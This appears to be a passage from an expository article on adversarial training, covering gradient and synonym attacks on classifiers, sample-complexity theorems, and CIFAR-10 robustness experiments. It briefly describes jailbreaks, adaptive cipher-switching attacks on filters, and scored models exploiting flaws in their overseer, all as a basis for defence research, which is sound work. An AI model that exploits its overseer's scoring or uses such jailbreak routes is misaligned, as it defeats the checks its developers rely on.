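# Learning to resist a new attack from a few examples: how much data adversarial training needs, and whether a defence can recover quickly

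## Adversarial training and what recovery from a new attack requires

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers attack a model with inputs designed to cause errors, train it to answer those inputs correctly, and then attack it again. The method grew out of work on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, and researchers have since tried it on text classifiers, Go-playing programs and language models.

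Adversarial training usually needs far more data than ordinary training to do well, and it prepares a model mainly for the kind of attack its trainers had in mind. When someone invents a new kind, the defender has a working model that is vulnerable to it and perhaps a handful of recorded examples. Whether those examples are enough to fix the vulnerability depends on what counts as data and what counts as fixing it.

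### Adversarial examples in images and text

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or composed to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, correctly labelled a panda, and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) have included the pair of pictures ever since.

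The shift takes a single calculation. A classifier in training has a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse, and calculus gives the direction in which each pixel must move for the loss to grow. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in its own harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and η the resulting change. Changing one pixel has little effect on its own. But in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes all push the output in the same direction and together move it by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and his co-authors think neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to apply to them. Other explanations have been proposed since, and the attack works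 whichever is right.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so an attack on text needs another definition of a small change. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used synonyms. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word of a text in turn to measure its effect on the classifier's score. It then replaces words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, starting with the most influential, until the classification changes. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. In the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". MIT News reported in 2020 that a classifier that had judged the original correctly got the new version wrong. On a set of longer film reviews, the same attack reduced the accuracy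 of BERT, a widely used language model of the period, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

When an attack replaces words in a text, the new words may alter its meaning, in which case the model may have made no mistake. Jin and colleagues asked human judges to compare whole sentences and got an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 on short film reviews. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge the individual word substitutions made by four such attacks, added a probabilistic analysis, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. The two groups measured different things, but the gap between their results shows how hard it is to decide which changes to a text should count. In most image work, by convention, the perturbation set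 (the changes an attacker may make to an input) contains every change that moves each pixel by at most ε.

### The training objective and one training step

Given a perturbation set, one can write down what a defender wants. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that became standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

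In this formula, x is a data point, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to x from the set S of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the highest loss L that any allowed change can cause. E is the average of that loss over the data distribution D, and training looks for the model parameters θ that minimize this average. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

In practice, adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and updating it. Suppose the model is training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the next picture shows a frog. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The program first shifts the pixel values randomly within that limit. It then computes how the current model's loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises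 the loss, and brings any pixel that has moved more than 8 from its original value back within the limit. It repeats this computation and adjustment until it has done them seven times. The altered picture still looks like a frog and keeps the label "frog". The program computes the model's loss on this picture and how that loss depends on the parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower it, as in ordinary training. For the next batch of pictures, it attacks the adjusted model. Each batch therefore requires seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training requires only one in total.

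The attack changes whenever the parameters do, so such a step might not move the model in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does for smooth loss functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

In adversarial training, the strength of the attack and the generation of new examples throughout training both seem to matter. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack and a large ε, it learned the narrow range of examples that attack produces and gained no resistance to a seven-step attack. Jin and colleagues generated examples only once. They collected altered reviews that fooled BERT, added them to the training data, retrained BERT from scratch and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack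 rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. They called the experiment preliminary, and text and images differ too much for a clean comparison, but in both cases the model learned to handle particular attack examples better than it learned to resist the attack in general.

A solution to the min-max problem protects against the changes in S but doesn't guarantee protection against others. If S contains only small pixel shifts, it doesn't include rotating a picture or putting a sticker in its corner. Here, a new attack is one that the defender left out of S.

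### Robust accuracy and sample complexity

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can make the worst allowed change to each input. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) states the definition in terms of error, counting a classifier f as wrong on a data point x with label y if f(x′) ≠ y for at least one allowed version x′ of x.

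On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a twenty-step version, so measured robustness depends on the attack. Nobody can try every allowed change, so a published robust accuracy is usually the accuracy against the best attack the testers had, and a better attack can only lower it.

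Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls the difference between the number needed for robust accuracy and the number needed for ordinary accuracy the sample complexity gap. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap can be large even for very simple data.

### Detection and repair in place of full robustness

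Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, argued for a more modest aim in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Image classifiers were still open to attack after nearly a decade of intense work, and he knew of no system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attacker. He gave researchers a 20% chance of solving the problem before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. He presented these figures as subjective guesses. They also use a low bar for "solved", under which attackers may still win small or temporary advantages as long as they cannot in practice cause a catastrophe.

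If nobody ever achieves even that, Gleave suggested that "it may be sufficient to detect exploitation and learn to defend against it online", meaning while the system is running. He thought this problem was easier than full robustness and that researchers had explored it relatively little. But he noted that a system that learns from the inputs it receives gives attackers some control over its training data, which they can use to poison it.

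The same essay also makes a narrower proposal about training. Often one model, the overseer, scores the outputs of another, and training then pushes the scored model to exploit any flaws in the scoring. Gleave proposed periodically returning the scored model to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it under the current overseer. The overseer then doesn't have to resist every exploit the first time it appears, as long as the same exploit doesn't keep working.

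That is a much weaker demand, but it is easy to meet only because engineers can rewind a training run, which they cannot do with a deployment. If a language model has given somebody workable instructions for a nerve agent, no later patch can take them back. So the argument for learning defences online is good where each successful attack does limited harm, as with spam or petty fraud, and poor where a single success can do severe harm. It also depends on attackers finding new holes more slowly than defenders close the old ones. Gleave cites cryptography as an encouraging precedent, because codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades until ciphers arrived that have so far held. For the pessimistic case, however, he guessed that the balance between attack and defence would stay fixed, with every generation of systems open to a new generation of attacks.

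Recovery means bringing a deployed defence back to an acceptable failure rate after a new attack has appeared. The defender first has to notice the attack. This is easier when a Go program starts losing to weak players than when someone jailbreaks a language model, which means using a prompt to get an answer the model's developers trained it to refuse, because a user who gets the answer they wanted has no reason to complain. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for quick responses to jailbreaks, and they assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after it has happened.

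Next the defender has to collect examples, and the more it needs, the more harm is done in the meantime. If an update needs k observed examples and the defender notices a fraction q of the successful attacks, about k/q attacks will have succeeded before the update can start. With k = 5 and q = 1/20, that is about a hundred attacks. A method that learns from a single example would reduce this to about twenty, as would keeping k = 5 and noticing one successful attack in four.

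To update the defence, the defender may retrain the model, write a filter, or adjust an input classifier, a separate model that reads each request and decides whether to block it before the main model answers. Any such update needs checking for two side effects before release. One is forgetting, where the updated model loses its resistance to earlier attacks, or some of its ordinary accuracy, while learning to resist the new one. The other is excessive caution, where the defence blocks harmless requests. A filter that blocks every request stops every attack, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) means little without the benign refusal rate (the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked).

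An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing it fail. For example, someone whose requests in a Caesar cipher no longer get through may try Morse code. If this small change restores the old success rate, the defender has learned to recognise only some examples and is back at the first stage with less time than before.

### Clean examples, observed attacks and generated variants

"A few examples" is ambiguous in this literature because a defence may use up to three kinds of data. Clean examples are unattacked data points, such as correctly labelled photographs. Observed attack examples are instances of a new attack that the defender has seen. Generated variants are further attack examples that the defender makes, either from observed ones or from a known recipe. In the jailbreak literature, making variants from observed examples is called proliferation.

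The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses tens of thousands of clean photographs and no observed attacks, because the set of allowed perturbations already specifies the attack. It generates a new variant of every photograph on each pass through the data. In the most demanding test by Peng and colleagues, the defender sees one successful jailbreak of each type, but a language model then writes 1,000 variants for each type, and the defence also uses a stock of harmless requests. One could say that this defence learns from one example of each type, counting only observed attacks, or from about a thousand, counting the generated variants.

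A result about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. When Schmidt and colleagues count examples, they count clean ones, for a learner whose designer knows the perturbation set from the start. What the learner lacks is information about the classes. Their theorem therefore leaves open how many sightings of an unfamiliar attack a defender needs in order to work out what the attacker is doing, and the answer may be one. An engineer who sees a single upside-down photograph understands the trick. She may still need a great many more photographs before her classifier handles upside-down ones reliably, so a small number of observed attacks does not imply a small number of clean examples either. (The problem that Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2020), take up is different again: their classifier must learn new classes of object from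 one or five images each while resisting a familiar attack, whereas here the classes are familiar and the attack is new.)

The number of generated variants is a poor measure of their usefulness unless their quality is also known. Goodfellow and his co-authors ran a control on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. They then trained it on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, which a computer can easily produce in any amount. It misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% after training with another. In high dimensions, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and almost none of the changes resemble what an attacker would choose.

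## Two Gaussian classes: one example for ordinary accuracy, many for robust accuracy

Nobody can yet prove how many photographs a neural network must train on to resist an attack. Schmidt and colleagues therefore studied telling apart two clouds of points, a problem simple enough for proofs. If robust accuracy requires extra data even there, it is less surprising that it does for photographs, and better training methods may not remove the need.

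### The model and the theorems

Each data point x is a list of d numbers, its features, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around a centre that depends on the label:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

The positive class is centred at θ and the negative class at −θ. The vector g holds d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. θ has length √d, so a typical feature is centred about 1 away from zero. The attacker can change each feature by at most ε. The learner is given ε and the form of the model but not θ, which it must estimate from labelled, unattacked examples.

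Suppose that σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Then, with high probability, one example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. For a robust error of 1%, one example is still enough if ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, and a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for larger ε up to 1/4. The main theorem is a lower bound. When σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), any algorithm that receives fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). This is at best slightly better than giving every input the same label, which has a robust error of one half.

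The lower bound applies to every algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power. With ε fixed, multiplying the number of features by 100 multiplies the examples needed for robust accuracy by about 10, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one example.

The growth rate in these theorems is more informative than the constants, which are loose. The version of the upper bound with explicit constants applies when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, and it gives 64ε²√d as a sufficient number of examples. For 100 million features and ε = 0.25, that is 40,000 examples, although a direct calculation shows that one example is enough at this noise level.

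### Why the noise cancels for ordinary inputs and not for attacked ones

The classifier behind the upper bounds multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results into a vector w, and labels a new point x by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. With one training example, w is θ plus noise, and if σ = 5 the noise is about five times as long as θ.

This noisy estimate works because, in high dimensions, its noise is almost perpendicular to θ and to the noise in any new example. When the classifier adds up d products to score a new positive point, the true parts add up to about d. The noisy parts are as often positive as negative, so they mostly cancel and leave a spread of about σ²√d. The true parts therefore outweigh the noise when σ² is well below √d, which is where the condition on d^(1/4) comes from.

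An attacker can prevent the cancellation. To lower the score as much as possible, he moves each feature by ε against the sign of the corresponding entry of w, which lowers the total by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Absolute values don't cancel, so every bit of noise in w now works for the attacker. Before the attack, the score of a positive point is normally distributed with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. The classifier's exact robust accuracy is therefore

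$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. With ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

Suppose θ is all ones, with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. After one example, ⟨w, θ⟩ is typically about 10,000, ‖w‖₁ about 40,700 and ‖w‖₂ about 510. Without an attack, the mean score is almost four standard deviations above zero, and the classifier labels over 99.9% of points correctly. The attack lowers the score by about 10,170, slightly more than the mean, so robust accuracy falls to about 47%, give or take eight points depending on the training example. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

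Needing four examples instead of one is a small burden. But now let d be 100 million and σ be 50, so σ is still half of d^(1/4).

| Features | Noise σ | Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 50 | 1 | over 99.9% | practically 0% |
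| 100 million | 50 | 100 | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 100 million | 50 | 104 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 million | 50 | 117 | over 99.9% | 99% |

One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but after one example the attack can lower the score by ten times its mean. Robust accuracy passes one half only at the 104th example. When the noise in w is large compared with its true part, the threshold is roughly n = (2/π)ε²σ², and since σ² is proportional to √d here, n is too. The change from almost no robustness to almost complete robustness is abrupt, so someone who tested this learner after 50 examples would see no robustness and could easily conclude that more data would not help.

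### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Averaging is a crude method, but no algorithm can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a logarithmic factor. The lower-bound proof works out everything that can be learned about θ from the examples, then lets the attacker cancel it.

The proof lets chance choose θ, drawing each coordinate from a standard normal distribution. The learner then sees n examples. Write z̄ for the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. By Bayes' rule, the learner's knowledge of θ is now a normal distribution with mean

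$$\mu' = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z$$

and variance σ²/(n + σ²) in each coordinate. This posterior distribution contains everything that the examples reveal about θ, whatever algorithm the learner runs.

Given the learner's data, the next positive point follows a normal distribution centred at μ′, and the next negative point follows one with the same shape and spread centred at −μ′. The attacker subtracts μ′ from every positive point and adds μ′ to every negative one, so the two distributions coincide, centred at the origin. Attacked positive and negative points are then equally likely to fall in the region that any classifier labels "positive", so the classifier is wrong half the time.

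The attacker may make this shift only if no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε. Before anyone has seen the examples, each coordinate of μ′ is a normal random number with standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), or about √n/σ while n is small. The largest of d such numbers is about √(2 log d) times that standard deviation. The shift is therefore allowed as long as n is below a constant times ε²σ²/log d. Substituting σ² proportional to √d gives the theorem.

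The real classes remain distinguishable under this attack. In the first example above, the true centres are 1 away from zero in every coordinate, four times as far as the attacker can move a point, and a classifier that used θ itself would have a robust accuracy of Φ(15), or practically 100%. The attack works because the learner's information about θ is spread over thousands of features, with so little in each that the attacker can erase it. The learner makes the errors described by the theorem only because its estimate of θ is inaccurate, and more examples would remove them.

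The proof needs only one shift per class. The attacker doesn't have to adapt it to the input or the classifier, so the same shift fools every learner trained on the same examples. Researchers had often seen adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, and here the transfer follows from the statistics alone. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that the bound applies even if nobody attacks individual inputs, as long as the class centres drift by up to ε in each coordinate between training and use.

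The logarithm leaves a large gap between the bound and what averaging needs. With 100 million features, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, the bound guarantees an expected robust error of at least 48% after four examples but gives almost no guarantee after six, whereas averaging needs more than a hundred. The gap arises because the proof's shift has to stay within ε even in the largest coordinate of μ′, which is far bigger than a typical one. Dan and colleagues (2020) later closed the gap by proving tight upper and lower bounds for two Gaussian classes under any norm, according to Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*.

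### Two-valued data, where a threshold removes the cost

The number of extra examples needed for robust accuracy depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. One class has a pattern θ of plus and minus ones, the other has the opposite pattern, and each feature of a data point matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. They called this the Bernoulli model and had in mind the handwritten digits of MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

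Ordinary learning is as easy here as in the Gaussian model. With 10,000 features, each agreeing with its class pattern 62.5% of the time (τ = 0.125), one example almost always gives an ordinary error below 1%. Robust learning is also as hard as before for linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the features, as the averaging classifier does. They need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If the attacker can move each feature by more than 3τ, or 0.375 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples it has learned from.

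But the classifier needs no extra data if it first replaces each feature with +1 when it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. An attacker who may change each feature by less than 1 can turn a +1 into 0.1 but never into a negative number, so this threshold restores the original data point exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

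Rounding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, because feature values are spread over the whole number line and a rounded value doesn't reveal what the original was before the attack. Every learner therefore needs extra data for robust accuracy in the Gaussian model, while only linear learners need it in the two-valued model. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a threshold layer on real pictures. It reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no noticeable difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, as expected, since their pixel values are not close to two-valued.

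A defender can choose a threshold like this only if she knows what the data look like and what the attacker can do. Rounding does not help against an attacker who flips some of the features from +1 to −1.

### Separation, learning rules and the cost in ordinary accuracy

Gaussian classes overlap a little at the edges, and most of the early theory dealt with classes that overlap or lie close together. In many real tasks the classes are further apart; for example, few photographs are halfway between a frog and a lorry. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore asked whether robust accuracy still needs more examples than ordinary accuracy when the classes are so cleanly separated that some linear classifier makes no mistakes even under attack.

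It does survive, at least in the worst case. The result concerns data whose overall diameter is at most a fixed multiple of the gap between the classes. On such data, the standard maximum-margin method, which puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes, has an expected ordinary error of order 1/n after n examples. But for every algorithm, there is some distribution of this kind on which its robust error is at least of order d/n. The attacker's reach can fill almost the whole gap, leaving very little room for a robust boundary, and a learner needs examples close to the gap to find that room.

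If the gap between the classes is wider than the attacker's reach by some margin γ, many boundaries can separate them robustly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case with a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, but it can still affect the error through Δ. Noise of size σ in each of d features puts a point about σ√d from its centre, while the two centres in the Gaussian model are 2√d apart. The squared ratio of the first distance to the second grows with σ², and so with √d in the regime where one example gives ordinary accuracy. Well-separated data can therefore be learned robustly from few examples only if they are also compact.

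Worst-case analysis over all distributions can hide the extra examples that robust learning needs. In a 2018 result discussed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cullina and colleagues measured how hard linear classifiers are to learn by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It was d + 1 both with and without an attacker. This doesn't conflict with the Gaussian theorem, because a bound for every distribution must cover some that are so hard that ordinary learning already needs as many examples as robust learning.

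For families of classifiers more complicated than linear ones, extra data may not help at all if the learner uses the wrong kind of rule. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) distinguishes proper learners, which must choose a classifier from a given family, from improper ones, which may return something outside it, such as a combination of several members. Adversarial training is usually proper, since it fixes a network architecture and looks for the parameters with the lowest worst-case loss on the training set. In ordinary learning, this restriction does no harm if the family has finite VC dimension, because picking the member with the fewest training errors works given enough data.

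Proper learning, where the learner must choose a classifier from a given family, can fail completely when there is an attacker. Take a set of positive data points far enough apart that the attacker can't move two of them to the same place. Each classifier in the family labels everything positive except its own set of points, each within the attacker's reach of a data point. All these classifiers behave identically on unattacked data, and the family is very simple, with a VC dimension of at most 1. Under attack, however, they fail on different data points, in every possible combination. For any sample size m, Montasser and colleagues built a family of this sort that defeats every proper learner given m examples. For each such learner, there is a distribution on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of a robust error above 1/8, even though some classifier in the family has no robust error.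 They then combined such families into one that no proper learner can learn robustly with any amount of data.

They also proved that an improper learner always succeeds when the VC dimension is finite, although the number of examples in their guarantee is sometimes exponential in that dimension. The hidden points are a mathematical construction, and nobody has shown that image classifiers fail for this reason. But the result means that poor robust accuracy on new data does not by itself prove that there was too little training data.

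More data can also widen the gap in loss on unattacked data between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, again using Gaussian classes, with weights of limited size and a loss equal to minus the score of the correct label. When every feature of the positive class has mean μ₀, the gap grows with every additional example if the attacker's limit ε is above μ₀. If ε is below μ₀, the gap grows at first and then shrinks towards zero. It starts to shrink later when the data are noisier or ε is closer to μ₀.

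This happens because a robust learner with this loss gives no weight to any feature whose estimated mean is smaller than ε, since an attacker could reverse its contribution. When ε is above μ₀, more data make the robust learner more likely to ignore every feature, while the ordinary model learns to use all of them.

This challenges the Gaussian theorem less than the title suggests, because Chen and colleagues measured loss on unattacked data, whereas the theorem concerns accuracy under attack. When ε is above μ₀, the attacker can move each class centre to the origin, so no classifier can be robust, and the robust learner gives up ordinary performance without gaining robustness. Schmidt and colleagues looked at small ε, where robustness is possible but the learner lacks data. If a defender chooses a perturbation set that allows changes larger than the differences between her classes, collecting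 more data will increase the ordinary performance she gives up.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to photographs. The survey *It Is All About Data* examined 77 papers on training data and robustness and found that most of the formal results rest on simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar need for extra data in their experiments on pictures, but they noted that the theorem might not apply to a real problem if the noise is smaller than the model assumes or if the learner has prior information about θ.

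### A defender who knows the classes and meets a new attack

A defender whose system has been running for some time has prior information about θ. When a new attack appears, she has plenty of clean data but lacks the description of the attack that the theorems assume.

Take the extreme case, in which the defender knows θ exactly. Let S be the new perturbation set, and suppose that whenever it contains a change δ it also contains the opposite change −δ. For any classifier w that goes by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the robust accuracy is

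$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\max_{\delta\in S}\langle w,\delta\rangle}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right)$$

A defender who knows S can use this formula to compute the accuracy of every possible w and choose the best, without any new data. If S is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed changes is itself allowed, the best choice is w = θ − δ*, where δ* is the point in S nearest to θ. The attacker can cancel δ* from the difference between the classes, so the best classifier relies on what is left.

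Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5, θ is all ones, and the defender has been using w = θ. A new attacker can change each of the first 100 features by up to 200 but can't touch the rest, as if by putting a sticker in the corner of a picture. The attacker can lower the score by 20,000. Since the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500, robust accuracy falls to practically zero. The nearest point δ* in the new set has ones in the first 100 places and zeros elsewhere, so the new classifier is the old one with its first 100 weights set to zero. Its average score is 9,900, with a standard deviation of about 497, and the attack has no effect on it.

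The defender used no attacked examples and no further clean ones. Her defence still works if the attacker also shifts every remaining feature by 0.25, with the average score about 15 standard deviations above zero.

A defender who knows θ only roughly can sometimes do as well. With 100 million features and σ = 50, a learner that has seen a single clean example could drop one million features that an attacker controls and still classify more than 99.9% of points correctly. If the new attack can change every feature by up to 0.25, the same learner needs about a hundred more clean examples to withstand it, even with a perfect description of the attack. The amount of clean data needed for recovery therefore depends on the attack, and a defender who already has extra clean data can withstand more kinds of attack without collecting more.

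Montasser and colleagues show that if an attacker can choose among k possible changes to each input, the number of clean examples their improper learner needs grows only about as fast as the logarithm of k. Doubling the list of known attacks therefore adds a modest amount to the requirement. This result holds for their learning rule and finite lists. It doesn't show that an existing network can learn to resist added attacks from so few extra examples.

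The defender still needs a description of S, which usually comes from looking at attacks. In the Gaussian model, a defender who has an attacked point and its true label can subtract the class centre, which leaves the attacker's change plus the ordinary noise. When the noise in a feature is 5, a change of 200 is obvious from one example, but a change of 0.25 is not. If the attacker repeats the same arbitrary pattern of these small changes, the defender must average about 400 examples to shrink the noise in each feature to the size of the change.

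But if she already suspects a particular pattern, she can test for it directly, and this alone usually reduces the number of sightings she needs from 400 to one. Suppose she guesses that the attacker moves every feature by 0.25 towards the other class. If she is right, the leftovers on a positive point should add up to about −2,500, with a standard deviation of 500.

Even a perfectly clear sighting of an attack shows only one of the changes the attacker can make. If the sticker appears in another corner tomorrow, a classifier that ignores the first 100 features is as exposed as before, since it still uses the other 9,900. The defender has to guess the other possible changes from this one example, and if she guesses too broadly, she throws away features that she needs for ordinary accuracy.

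## CIFAR-10: from 50,000 photographs to millions of generated images

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square. Its small size means experiments take little computing, and researchers have used it for years to measure how much adversarial training benefits from extra data. Nearly all of these studies use the same limit as Mądry and colleagues, a change of at most 8 to each pixel value, and every robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 below refers to that perturbation set.

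### Robust on the training photographs only

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It learned to classify almost all the training photographs correctly under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test photographs was only 47%, compared with about 87% on unaltered ones. On MNIST, a network's accuracy under attack was about 90% on test digits and little different on training digits. The CIFAR-10 network was evidently large enough to resist attacks on the 50,000 training photographs, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new ones, which usually means there was too little data.

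To measure the need for data directly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. For every subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best accuracy that any of their networks reached, so that a badly chosen training setting would not be mistaken for a lack of data. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without one. Only SVHN had enough images to show both kinds of accuracy levelling off, and ordinary accuracy did so with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

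CIFAR-10 was less informative, because no method known in 2018 got above 50% accuracy on it, even against a mild attacker. Unlike the theorem about Gaussian classes, these curves come from particular networks trained in one way, so another method might need fewer images.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Part of the shortfall came from training for too long. In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new data tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can instead reduce robust accuracy on new data. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout its training. Robust accuracy on test photographs rose to 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the program starts adjusting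 the network in smaller steps. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on the training photographs.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. It was worst on ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs. Robust accuracy there, with each pixel change limited to 4, fell from 37.3% to about 14.5% when they continued training networks that others had released.

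Early stopping avoids most of the loss. The developer sets aside some training photographs, tests the network on them under attack after each pass, and keeps the version that does best. With 1,000 photographs set aside, a fairly small network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version that scored highest on the test set itself.

Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method that treats ordinary accuracy and stable answers under attack as two separate training goals, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. Researchers regarded this as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture and against the same attack.

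Early stopping avoids the robustness lost to overtraining, but it adds no information beyond what is in the training photographs. Rice and colleagues also tried common remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, blanking out patches of the pictures, and blending pairs of pictures together. None of these, alone or combined with early stopping, did significantly better than early stopping by itself. Larger networks reached higher peak robustness but still overfitted. Only adding half a million more photographs clearly helped. Combined with early stopping, the extra photographs raised the small network's robust accuracy to 59.8%. They also eliminated severe overfitting, although accuracy still varied a lot from one training pass to the next.

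### Half a million photographs with machine-made labels

Those photographs came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled selection from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection assembled from web searches. Most pictures in that collection show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and having people sort and label them would be expensive, so Carmon and colleagues used ordinary classifiers for both tasks.

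They first trained a network to recognise eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and an eleventh for everything else. For each of the ten, they took the 50,000 pictures that scored highest for that class, leaving out any that closely resembled a test photograph. A second network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, labelled these 500,000 pictures. They then ran adversarial training with the TRADES objective on all 550,000 pictures.

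The resulting network had 28 layers and ten times the standard width. It reached 89.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy against an iterative attack that Carmon and colleagues had tuned to defeat it. In the same comparison, the published TRADES network reached 84.9% ordinary accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy. After further tests, Carmon and colleagues attributed the seven-point gain in robust accuracy to the added pictures.

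They also trained a network on the same 550,000 pictures without attacking any of them. It correctly classified 96.4% of unaltered test photographs but none of the attacked ones. More data of this kind helps a network resist attacks only if training includes attacked versions of the pictures.

The first 100,000 added pictures produced about half the gain of the full 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the shape of this curve, because the best training settings change with the amount of data and the team could not tune each run equally well.

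### Why distinct images matter more than labels

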